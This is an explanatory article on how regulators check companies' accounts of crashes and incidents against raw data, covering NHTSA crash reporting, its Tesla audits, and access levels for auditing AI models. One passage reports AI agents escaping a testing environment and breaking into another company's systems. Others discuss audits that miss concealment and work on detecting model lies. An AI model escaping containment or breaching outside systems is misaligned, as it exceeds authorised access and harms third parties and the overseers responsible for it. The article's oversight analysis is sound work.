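# How regulators check company accounts against raw logs and data

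## Why would a regulator want the records as well as the company's account?

When a car crashes, a reactor trips or an AI system misbehaves, the regulator usually hears of it from the company that built or runs the system. The company account is what the company tells people about the event in a report, briefing, filing or public statement. The underlying records are the data that sensors, cameras and computers stored at the time, before anyone summarised them. To check the account against the records, some regulators require a standard form, some demand the files behind it, and some in nuclear power and banking place their own staff inside the company. Governments are now deciding which of these methods to apply to the developers of advanced AI models.

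A regulator wants the records because the same company holds the evidence, writes the summary and faces the consequences of bad news, such as a recall, a lost permit or a lawsuit. This can affect what the regulator learns even if nobody lies. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that a typical crash report takes two hours of work: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. Together, these people choose which of the facts the car recorded go into the narrative.

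Company accounts are still useful to NHTSA, whose staff use them to pick out the crashes that deserve a closer look. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from some 110 companies. When commenters proposed independent verification of the reports, it declined because verification would delay them and it wants to hear of a crash while the evidence is fresh. It added that it investigates further where appropriate and does not rely entirely on self-reporting. But because staff see the account first and use it to choose which crashes to examine, a bland account may mean that nobody ever asks for the records.

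### How an account can mislead without a false sentence

Most simply, a company's account can leave out something important. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise left out of its first crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The rules can also allow omissions. NHTSA's order covers physical impacts, and the agency has declined to add near-misses because of the extra burden on companies. A company whose cars swerve around cyclists at the last moment every night can therefore comply fully without reporting any of these incidents.

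An accurate account can also come too late to be useful. For serious crashes, the order gives companies five days to report, counted from the day they receive notice of the crash from any source. In March 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E with its hands-free driving system on struck two stationary cars in Philadelphia, and two people died. According to a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, Ford learned of the crash about a month later, when the board's investigators asked for details, and reported it to NHTSA only after that. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports objected that Ford had been collecting data from its cars all along to study how the system performed, through programs that it had not designed to transmit crash data.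 This is not evidence of concealment, but NHTSA still went about a month without a report of the two deaths.

Whether a company must report an event also depends on how the event is classified. The order distinguishes an automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions while engaged, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise. If the only serious consequence of a crash is that the car is towed away, the company must report it for an automated driving system but not for Level 2. AI law has a similar problem. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the breach did not trigger compulsory reporting. California's SB 53 requires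 reports only of "critical safety incidents", which lawmakers defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

A crash rate also depends on its denominator, the number the crashes are divided by. Five crashes in ten million miles sounds far better than five crashes in 200,000 miles of night driving, and both figures may be correct. Manufacturers have the figures for vehicles on the road and miles travelled, but NHTSA has cautioned readers of its crash data that companies do not report them. In 2026 the agency decided against adding mileage to the order, which it regards as a source of early warnings rather than a way to compare technologies. It can still ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. A regulator that has the records can sort the events again and choose its own denominator.

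### What counts as an underlying record

A vehicle's sensor data are the readings from its cameras, radar and, on many automated cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), along with the software's interpretation of those readings. Video may come from the car or from a bystander. Telematics are data that the car transmits to its maker while in use, and their contents vary widely between makers.

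The event data recorder stores speed, braking and throttle position in the moments before a crash. Under NHTSA's 2006 rule, it captures five seconds at two samples a second, and only if the impact passes a threshold or a device such as an airbag deploys. A light impact with a pedestrian may therefore go unrecorded. NHTSA's research found that five seconds was often too short for crashes at intersections and for cars that leave the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets out a phased move to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The change begins in September 2028 and reaches all new vehicles with recorders from the larger manufacturers in September 2031.

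The Philadelphia crash shows how much an investigator's findings can depend on which record they open. The airbag module recorded five seconds of nearly constant speed, between 70.9 and 72.4 mph, with no braking or evasive steering. The driver-monitoring module classed the driver as attentive with high confidence, but its only still image, taken two seconds before impact, showed a dark object in the driver's left hand. The hands-free system's module recorded that the car registered a stationary vehicle ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where automatic braking needs 5. The car's automatic emergency call included its speed (64 mph) and the state of the airbags, but nothing about driver assistance. The NTSB had to ask Ford technicians to retrieve and decrypt the data from the driver-monitoring and hands-free modules.

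For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of crash data is the evaluation transcript, which is the full record of a test run, including prompts, outputs, calls to software tools and any recorded reasoning. Deployment logs contain the same kind of material from real use by customers or the company's own staff. Incident records are the alerts, tickets and messages produced while people deal with a failure. They are partly accounts, since people write them, but usually before the company has settled on its version of events. A model checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. Unlike the other records, it can be run again, so a regulator can use it to produce evidence that did not exist at the time of the incident.

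### Six levels of access

Regulators get at this material to very different degrees.

| Level of access | Who selects the evidence | What the regulator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The company | Whether the statement fits police reports, witnesses and earlier statements | Whatever the company left out |
| Standard report | The regulator sets the fields and the company fills them in | Whether the answers are complete, prompt and consistent with outside sources | The data behind each answer; events outside the reporting criteria |
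| Records on request | The regulator names the records and the company finds and exports them | The company's account of that event, moment by moment | Records that nobody thought to request; records that the company lost or withheld |
| Continuous data feed | Regulator and company fix a specification in advance | Patterns across many events; rates, with the denominator | Anything outside the specification; why people decided as they did |
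| Inspector on site | The inspector, as far as access and time allow | Whether staff work as the documents describe; what they knew and when | Private conversations; systems that the inspector does not know about or cannot interpret |
| The regulator's own re-run | The regulator, who designs the test | Whether the system behaves as the company claims, and what changes the result | Whether the copy matches the system in use; what staff knew |

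In an invented example, a robotaxi turning right late on a wet October night hits a cyclist at about 14 mph and breaks her wrist. Its operator, Tarrant, had sent new software to its cars four days earlier.

Tarrant announces that one of its cars and a cyclist came into contact at low speed, that the car braked, that the cyclist went to hospital with a minor injury, and that this is the fleet's first injury in eight million miles. All of this is true, but the regulator can check it against little more than the police report and the cyclist's own account.

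The standard report adds that the automated system was on, that the car was turning right within its set operating conditions, and that Tarrant has video. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* shows that on the real form a company only marks whether video, telematics or recorder data exist, and does not submit the files themselves. In its narrative, Tarrant repeats that the car braked.

The regulator is suspicious of that sentence, so it sends an information request, a legally binding letter that demands specified answers, documents or data. It asks for all video and sensor data from 30 seconds before the impact. The event data recorder is empty because the impact was too light to trigger it. The regulator learns from the sensor log that the software detected the cyclist, then lost track of her for 1.2 seconds, about 25 feet of travel at that speed. The car did brake, 0.3 seconds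 before the impact. But the request covered one crash, so the regulator cannot tell whether this was a rare event or happens regularly.

Suppose that Tarrant's cars also send the regulator a continuous feed of every lost detection and the miles they drive. The feed shows ten more losses of the same kind since the update, all at night. Tarrant didn't have to report them because none ended in contact. The feed also shows that the cars have driven 50,000 night miles on the new software. They drove nearly all of the eight million in Tarrant's announcement on older versions. One injury is too few to calculate a reliable rate, whichever mileage the regulator uses, but losing track of eleven cyclists in 50,000 miles is a pattern. The feed doesn't show who at Tarrant knew about it.

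A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who normally works at the regulated site. By reading the engineers' tickets and sitting in on release meetings, she might learn that an engineer reported the fault two days before the crash and that a manager put off the repair until the next scheduled release. She would not know what they said to each other in the car park, and she could not tell from the ticket whether the engineer was right about the cause.

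To settle the cause, the regulator runs the software itself. It replays the stored sensor data through a copy of the new version and gets the same gap of 1.2 seconds. With the old version there is no gap, and the simulated car stops short of the cyclist. The regulator can then vary the rain, the street lighting and the cyclist's clothing to find out when the fault appears, which it could not learn from the log of a single night. These results depend on Tarrant having handed over the right copy. A regulator that re-ran the software but sent no inspector would also know why the car hit the cyclist but never learn of the postponed repair, so the levels don't build on each other as neatly as they appear to in the table.

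*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits in AI audits by private organisations, which it sorts into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing through the company's own interface. They take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. With months of work, samples of the test logs, staff interviews and the chance to repeat some of the company's evaluations, auditors could catch a company that had selected its favourable results. They would still miss a training run that the company had hidden from them. Brundage and colleagues would want full access to the models and continuous monitoring over several years to detect one, but they judged this not yet feasible.

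How much a re-run yields depends on how far into the model the regulator can look. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model's internals they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The researchers ran both tests on small classifiers they had made themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a large commercial model. They also tested lie detection on four large language models, where the first layer of internals they opened to the auditor was the crucial one. A right to query a checkpoint will probably be enough for some inquiries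 but not for others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) estimates that the most experimental of the deep tests would need more than 20 business days.

### Who may look, and by what right

A regulator may see much more than the public does. NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but it first removes personal details and anything the company has claimed as confidential business information, which is material a company gives a regulator and asks it to withhold from the public. According to Consumer Reports, companies may claim this for the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its set operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA staff can read all three, but state governments get only the redacted version because federal law bars the agency from sharing the rest. In the invented case, the regulator could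 be watching Tarrant's video while a newspaper had a report with no narrative. This confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to hand over raw data, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the regulator used the data.

It matters just as much whether the company can refuse. Federal law lets NHTSA order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. Private evaluators of AI such as METR and Redwood Research have no such power and see only what a company agrees to show them. The same is true of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company by agreement and have access close to an employee's. Goyal and colleagues note that after the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions settled in advance, and could not query the main model involved. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes supervision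 by contract as a start, but concedes that a contract cannot bind a company that refuses to sign, and that it binds signatories least when the stakes are highest. A developer could respond to an order to stop that would set it back years by pulling out of the arrangement or carrying on in another country.

A regulator with the legal power to demand records may still be unable to use it. A crash on a public road tends to leave witnesses, a police report and a damaged car, so NHTSA generally has some reason to ask. An AI model that a company uses only internally may leave no evidence outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting circular problem: to establish that a law applies, the regulator needs facts such as the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, but it cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it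 has established that the law applies.

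## What must companies report after an automated-vehicle crash?

Before 2021, NHTSA had no dependable way to learn whether a car had been steering itself when it crashed. Carmakers filed early-warning reports about deaths and injuries, but only quarterly. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), those reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, and a company had to include a death only if someone had already alleged a defect. Companies that operated automated vehicles without making them generally did not have to file.

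NHTSA issued the Standing General Order on 29 June 2021 to fill this gap, using its power to demand reports under 49 U.S.C. § 30166(g). The agency treats automated driving and driver-assistance systems, including prototypes and software, as motor vehicle equipment, so the companies that make them must recall them if they are defective. NHTSA uses the crash reports to check whether companies are meeting that duty.

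The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has served with it. There were 108 at the start, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and NHTSA counted 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm. Car owners, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

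### When the duty to report begins

The reporting deadline starts to run when a company receives notice of a crash in any form, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company does not need to have verified the information, because NHTSA also requires reports of alleged crashes. The only exception is when a company knows of a crash solely from another company's report to NHTSA and has nothing materially different to add.

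This definition is broad, but it does not require a company to look for crashes. A company that has filed an incomplete report does not have to seek the missing details either, but it must send an update if it receives them.

A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle counts as involved even if it hits nothing, for example if it brakes or swerves in a way that contributes to a collision between two other vehicles.

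The automated system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. Since 2023 the order has also counted failed attempts to switch the system on, because NHTSA wants to catch "mode confusion", in which drivers are mistaken about whether the car is driving. For example, a driver might press the button and take his hands off the wheel even though the car has rejected the request.

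### How the thresholds and deadlines have changed

NHTSA has issued four versions of the order. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required companies to report any serious crash within one day. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed six weeks later and only replaced a PDF form with a web form. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) allowed five days if the only serious consequence was that an air bag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. The third amendment, which NHTSA signed in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and made by far the largest cuts to the reporting requirements.

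In the table, a "vulnerable road user" is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. Each row applies to both automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance unless it names only one of them.

| Most serious feature of the crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
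| A vehicle in the crash strikes a vulnerable road user | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
| A vulnerable road user contributes to the crash, but nothing strikes them | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | No longer a reason to report |
| An air bag deploys | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
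| A vehicle needs towing (automated driving) | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing (Level 2) | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | No report |
| Anything less serious (automated driving) | By the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month, but only for some crashes |
| Anything less serious (Level 2) | No report | No report | No report |

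Since June 2025, a company has had to file a monthly report on a minor automated-vehicle crash only if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000, its vehicle was the only one involved, or its vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. Before then, it had to report every minor crash.

The third amendment also removed the fixed tenth-day update that followed a company's first report. Companies previously had to report important new information about any crash they had reported. They now have to do so only for crashes on the five-day track, and only if the information affects one of nine fields on the form. The order does not require them to update a monthly report if they later learn something new about the crash.

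NHTSA dropped two other duties at the same time. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, such as its maker and its operator, one report is now enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Companies with nothing to report also no longer have to confirm this every month. That saves paperwork, but when a company files nothing, regulators can't tell from that alone whether it had no reportable crashes or failed to report them.

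The supporting statement gives several reasons for replacing the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies had also complained that rushing led to mistakes. In NHTSA's experience, most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. If NHTSA rarely acted on day two, it probably lost little by waiting until day five. The direct contacts are less reassuring, because they are voluntary and the company decides which crashes are noteworthy.

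### What is on the form

Companies use the same form for five-day reports, monthly reports and updates. They identify the company and the vehicle, and report the type of road, its surface, what the vehicle hit and whether police investigated. They also state whether the vehicle was within its set operating conditions ("operational design domain").

The nine fields that can trigger an update suggest what NHTSA considers essential. They are the vehicle identification number, whether the system was engaged, the source of the company's information, the most serious injury alleged, the damage to the vehicle, its movement before the crash, the air bags, the types of data available, and the narrative. If a company cannot answer a question, it must explain why.

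In the narrative, the company describes in its own words what happened before, during and after the crash. Details that the fixed fields do not cover, such as the timing of a traffic light, can only go here. The company has more control over this field than any other, and some companies, including Tesla, have claimed it as confidential business information.

The 2025 changes may have made it harder to connect a crash with a software update. The 2023 order's instructions on confidentiality mention separate fields for hardware and software versions. The 2025 instructions replace these with a single field for the version of the automation feature, which the company may fill with a trade name. A trade name does not show whether a fault arrived with a recent update.

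### Two crashes under the 2023 and 2025 rules

Suppose a car run by Tarrant, the invented robotaxi operator, hit the cyclist on Friday 10 October and alerted the control room at once. Tarrant has to report the crash under either set of rules, because the cyclist was a vulnerable road user and went to hospital.

Under the 2023 rules, the first report is due on Saturday 11 October, as the one-day deadline makes no allowance for weekends. Tarrant must file a second, complete report on Monday 20 October, whether or not it has learned anything in the meantime. Under the 2025 rules, the first report is due on Wednesday 15 October and there is no fixed date for a second. If Tarrant receives relevant new information later in October, it has until Monday 17 November to file an update. (The deadline is the 15th, but that is a Saturday, and the monthly deadlines do move for weekends.)

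On 16 October, one of Tarrant's engineers opens the sensor log and finds that the software lost track of the cyclist for 1.2 seconds. Under the 2023 rules, Tarrant would have to decide four days later whether to include this in its second report. Under the 2025 rules, it can wait another month and might not file at all. Its lawyers could argue that the lost detection explains the crash but doesn't change its description, so the narrative needs no correction. NHTSA would probably disagree, but it would first have to find out about the log, which neither version requires Tarrant to send.

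In a second crash, a cyclist swerves in front of a Tarrant car, the car brakes hard, and a van runs into the back of it. The cyclist rides away, nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $800. In 2023 Tarrant would have had one day to report this, because someone outside a vehicle had allegedly contributed to the crash by affecting how the car drove. Under the 2025 rules it doesn't have to report the crash, because nothing struck the cyclist, the damage is below $1,000, and the van hit the car. If the damage came to $1,500, Tarrant would have to file a monthly report.

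NHTSA says it designed these limits to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. But the order does not require the car to be stationary, so the limits also filter out minor crashes in which an automated car brakes suddenly for no good reason and the driver behind cannot stop. A regulator looking for software faults would want to know about those crashes.

### The 2026 renewal

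Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects information from the public. On 6 March 2023, the office gave NHTSA a three-year approval to collect the crash reports. NHTSA began the renewal on 4 March 2026, two days before the approval was due to expire.

In its notice of 26 May, NHTSA asked for a "reinstatement" of the collection instead of the extension it had sought earlier, which suggests that the previous approval had lapsed. A lapse could matter legally, because nobody has to respond to a federal information collection that lacks a valid control number. But the supporting statement still describes the collection as currently approved, and NHTSA kept publishing reports that companies had filed up to mid-May.

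NHTSA estimates that reporting takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down 39 percent from 31,319 under the previous approval. It values this time at about $2.4 million, or some $22,000 for the average company. The cost varies widely, since NHTSA expects some companies to file far more reports than others, but these are small sums for companies that build cars. The extra burden therefore seems a weak reason for NHTSA to refuse to collect mileage, although it also objects that mileage would change the purpose of the order.

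NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and most supported renewing the order. The officials who license drivers and register vehicles backed it in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wanted a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA replied that companies can file early to avoid a weekend. One commenter proposed removing Level 2 driver assistance from the order, but NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had contributed to many investigations.

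Consumer Reports and others raised concerns about the definitions of a crash and of notice, but NHTSA left both unchanged. Other commenters asked for more detail about each crash, such as traffic-signal phases or congestion. NHTSA considered this too burdensome for a first report and said it could request such details if it suspected they mattered. It also kept the 30-second window, partly to keep new reports comparable with old ones, but invited research on whether 30 seconds is the right length.

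NHTSA left the order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a regulation. If it publishes a proposal, the public may be able to comment on the scope of the reporting as well as the paperwork. Without a regulation or another renewal, the duty to report will end in April 2028, three years after NHTSA signed the third amendment.

### What the report counts cannot show

NHTSA estimates that each year 43 companies with Level 2 systems will file initial reports on about 3,704 crashes, and 67 companies with automated driving systems will file them on about 5,425. The agency says the Level 2 figure is consistent with the number of reports it has received since the rules changed.

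NHTSA expects more crash reports for automated driving than for Level 2, even though millions of cars have Level 2 and automated vehicles are still rare. The automated-driving total of 5,425 includes 2,615 reports of minor crashes that companies do not have to report for Level 2. On the five-day track, NHTSA expects 2,810 reports for automated driving and 3,704 for Level 2. Without fleet sizes and mileage, neither the totals nor the five-day counts can show which technology is safer.

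Reported crash counts also depend on how companies find out about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that automated driving systems typically have many sensors and good data links, so their operators can report quickly and in detail. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some of these cars record or transmit very little. The manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that driver assistance was on unless the owner mentions it. A company whose cars transmit crash data at once can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just as often, and a manufacturer could in principle improve its public record by collecting less data.

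A single crash can appear several times in the files, so counting rows overstates the number of crashes. Each update counts as a new version of the report, and two companies may both report a crash if they have different information. NHTSA adds an identifier that links reports of the same incident, but the link can fail if the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong.

Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes mistakenly reported Level 2 assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records. The agency used to sort crashes by the system the vehicle was equipped with, but now sorts them by the system that was engaged. Reports that do not identify the system go in a third file, so a researcher who downloads only the two main files will miss them.

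The third amendment narrowed the reporting criteria, so a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would not by itself show that the roads had become safer. NHTSA also predicts that companies will update only 9 percent of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4 percent of those on automated-driving crashes, so the account a company writes within five days of notice will usually be its final one.

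Outsiders can't tell whether companies report on time, because NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each date to protect personal information. If a report is dated the same month as the crash, the company may have filed it after two days or after twenty. NHTSA has the full dates and can check whether a report was on time.

### What California and the United Kingdom add

NHTSA prefers consistent federal requirements to what it regards as an onerous patchwork of state reporting rules. But California law requires companies to preserve sensor data from before a crash, which the federal order does not. Under section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, before moving from testing automated cars to deploying them, a manufacturer must certify that each car has a separate mechanism for storing sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision. The manufacturer must keep the data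 in a read-only format for three years.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government powers to demand information from the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles, require people to attend interviews, and search business premises under a warrant. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds it, can commit a crime, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. In 2025 the government announced that the full scheme would take effect in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience yet of how these powers work after a real crash.

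## How does NHTSA deal with late, incomplete and redacted reports?

NHTSA receives the full dates of each crash and each report, so its staff can spot long delays that aren't visible in the public files. In August 2025 it opened an audit of Tesla (case AQ25002) after finding that the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), lists 123 reports by number. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. Most of the crashes had to be reported within one or five days.

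NHTSA wanted to know what caused the delays, whether any crashes were still missing, and whether the late reports contained all the required data. Early discussions with Tesla suggested a problem with its data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, 212 days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The crash involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is Level 2 driver assistance despite its name. In October 2024, Electrek reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility, after identifying four crashes. NHTSA might have started sooner if it had learned of the death in December 2023, although it may also have waited for a pattern to emerge.

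A gap of this kind does not prove that Tesla broke the rules. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of a crash, and only Tesla's own records can show which day that was.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated 10 October, contains seven groups of questions. Many of them test whether a data fault explains the delays.

For each of the 123 reports, Tesla had to give the date it first had notice of the crash and explain the time between the crash and the report. If Tesla heard in June of a crash in January and reported it the next day, the report was on time. It is less clear whether the report was on time if the car sent a signal to Tesla's servers in January but nobody looked at it until June. Since a signal from a car counts as notice under the order, NHTSA has a good argument that the reporting period began in January.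 Tesla could reply that it had no notice until its software or staff recognised the signal as a crash.

NHTSA also asked how Tesla had learned of each crash. In some reports, Tesla gave the source as "Other: Internal Data Process Review". The agency asked what information that label referred to, what each relevant employee had done to discover the crash, and when the first of them was notified. It also asked Tesla to explain seven other labels, including "Data Privacy Request", "Employee Verbal Notification" and "NTSB". The answers could change the date of first notice. If an employee told a colleague in March about a crash that an engineering review found again in July, the reporting deadline would run from March. The "NTSB" label suggests that Tesla, like Ford after the Philadelphia crash, learned of at least one crash from federal investigators.

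The second request covers Tesla's whole procedure for finding reportable crashes since August 2021, including the date of every change. Tesla also had to explain who checks that its reports are complete and accurate, and how often. NHTSA could use this information to tell whether a sound procedure broke down or the procedure would have missed the crashes anyway.

NHTSA asked how Tesla learns that its reporting tools have stopped working, which offices must repair them, and how quickly. It also demanded a chronology of every outage since 12 August 2021 that may have affected reporting, with start and end dates, the cause, the repair and the crash reports affected. NHTSA can use the dates to check whether an outage could explain each late report. For example, an outage from March to May could explain why Tesla was late in reporting a crash in April, but not one in August.

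The cars may also have been at fault. NHTSA had preliminary information that communication problems with one or more modules had affected the data Tesla received. It asked Tesla which modules and reports were affected, and what it had changed in the modules' design or supply. It excluded modules damaged in the crash because it was looking for parts that did not perform as designed. Tesla also had to give the date of any assessment that identified such a part. A fault would be a weaker excuse if Tesla had diagnosed it two years earlier and kept reporting late.

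Tesla says it has fixed the problem, and NHTSA's sixth request gives the agency a way to check. Tesla must list every change to the systems that automatically search its data for crashes and alert staff, including the date, the reason and whether the change was permanent. The list should include the fix, if Tesla made one, and might also include an earlier change that caused the problem.

The last questions concern crashes that Tesla may never have reported. NHTSA asked what Tesla does when a customer complains or sues but its own data do not support the allegation. The order covers alleged crashes, so a company that waits for its telematics to confirm them will report too few. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA staff knew about from a September 2025 article in *The Independent*. According to the headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver.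 NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of breaking the rules in this case, but the driver being drunk would not by itself excuse a company from reporting a crash if someone alleged that driver assistance was on.

By then NHTSA understood that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify crashes as intended, and that Tesla was working through the older data. It asked Tesla to confirm that it had finished, and to name any other data source for which its reporting might still be incomplete.

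NHTSA had asked for more two weeks earlier. In the September version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it said it had received allegations of unreported crashes with driver assistance on. It demanded that Tesla list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company knew about from consumer claims and had not reported. For each crash, Tesla had to give the software version, any injuries and the owner's contact details, which would have let NHTSA call the owner. In October, NHTSA replaced this demand with the questions about procedure and the single crash from the press, and gave no reason. The new questions are much easier to answer, but they give NHTSA fewer facts to check with anyone outside Tesla.

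### The penalties and the outcome

Tesla faces the same penalties for a late or incomplete answer as for a late crash report. The fine is up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. If NHTSA found that all 123 reports were late and treated them as one series, the fine would reach the maximum once each report was 41 days overdue, and further delay would not increase it.

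Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day its answers were due. NHTSA seems to have allowed more time for the rest, since Tesla later referred to a due date of 16 January 2026. In March 2026 Electrek still counted the audit among NHTSA's open inquiries into Tesla. NHTSA has published no finding, penalty or closing notice.

The public may never read Tesla's explanation. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter sent with the initial response, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity". Tesla's lawyer wrote that the response reveals how the company identifies and investigates incidents and assesses its own data sources, all of which NHTSA is auditing.

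### What a demand for raw data involves

The audit is mainly about dates and procedures. When NHTSA suspects a problem with how a car drives, it also asks for the recordings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, asked Tesla about cars that had run red lights or entered the wrong lane with FSD engaged. NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under the order and 4 media reports. Most of its evidence came from outside the order, which does not require a company to report a car that runs a red light and hits nothing.

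NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each month, split by whether FSD was engaged. The order doesn't require this mileage, which is needed to calculate incident rates. The agency also asked for 33 pieces of information about every relevant complaint or report. Tesla had to send the vehicle's data logs, event-recorder reports, video, recordings of the car's central display and any police report as well.

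For each crash, Tesla had to write a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline had to include how the software classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, the car's next planned action and the information it gave the driver. Tesla also had to judge whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome. The timeline is still a company account, but NHTSA can compare it with the logs and video.

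Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, it asked for five more weeks on most of them. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) lists Tesla's reasons. Tesla said its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records, and staff still had to read 8,313 records at about 300 a day. It also said that the holidays had taken up about two weeks and that answering three large information requests at once affected the quality of its responses.

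Tesla's search determines which incidents NHTSA will see. If Tesla searches for "red light", it may miss an owner who wrote that the car "sailed through the junction". NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to describe its search methods and criteria in detail. NHTSA could then object to a poor search, but it would not know what a better one would have found.

Tesla expected to process about ten incidents a week once it had its list. At that rate, a list as long as NHTSA's own collection of 80 complaints and reports would take about eight weeks.

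In February Tesla asked for another two weeks to prepare the files. According to NHTSA's second extension memo, these included recordings from the controller area network (the internal network that connects a car's components), event-recorder data, video and PAR files. Tesla had to convert them to a readable format before sending them. A regulator that asks for raw data therefore often depends on the company's software to make the data readable, and it may also need the original files to check the conversion.

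Tesla obtained a third extension in March, to 13 April, for its internal tests and its record of software changes. NHTSA noted in the extension memo an agreement that these documents would cover only "FSD (Supervised)". The December letter had covered all versions, including the earlier "FSD (Beta)". The narrower scope probably saved a lot of work, but NHTSA may see less of how the fault developed.

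The extensions moved the final deadline back by twelve weeks. NHTSA granted each request within three days, which suggests it preferred a complete answer to a quick one.

NHTSA can get data much faster when it names the crashes. In the investigation of poor visibility, it asked Tesla on 2 December 2025 for data on 22 crashes that the company had reported under the order. Tesla responded two weeks later, with another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). On 3 March 2026 NHTSA asked about eight more, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) for that submission is dated six days later. Tesla did not have to search thousands of complaints to find these crashes. But a regulator can only name crashes it already knows about, so this method depends on the original reports.

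### Why Tesla gave two different counts

In January 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24033) of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners use a phone to bring a parked car to them. Some cars using it had hit gates, bollards and parked cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) asked Tesla for crash data and counts of the complaints it had received.

The NHTSA file contains two sets of counts from Tesla. In its original response of 28 March 2025, the company found 93 reports of property damage involving 47 vehicles. In an "updated run" of 10 November, it found 49 reports involving 35 vehicles. Its count of field reports fell from 36 to 10, and its count of service visits from 41 to 14. A reader could easily conclude that Tesla had removed nearly half the reports from its count.

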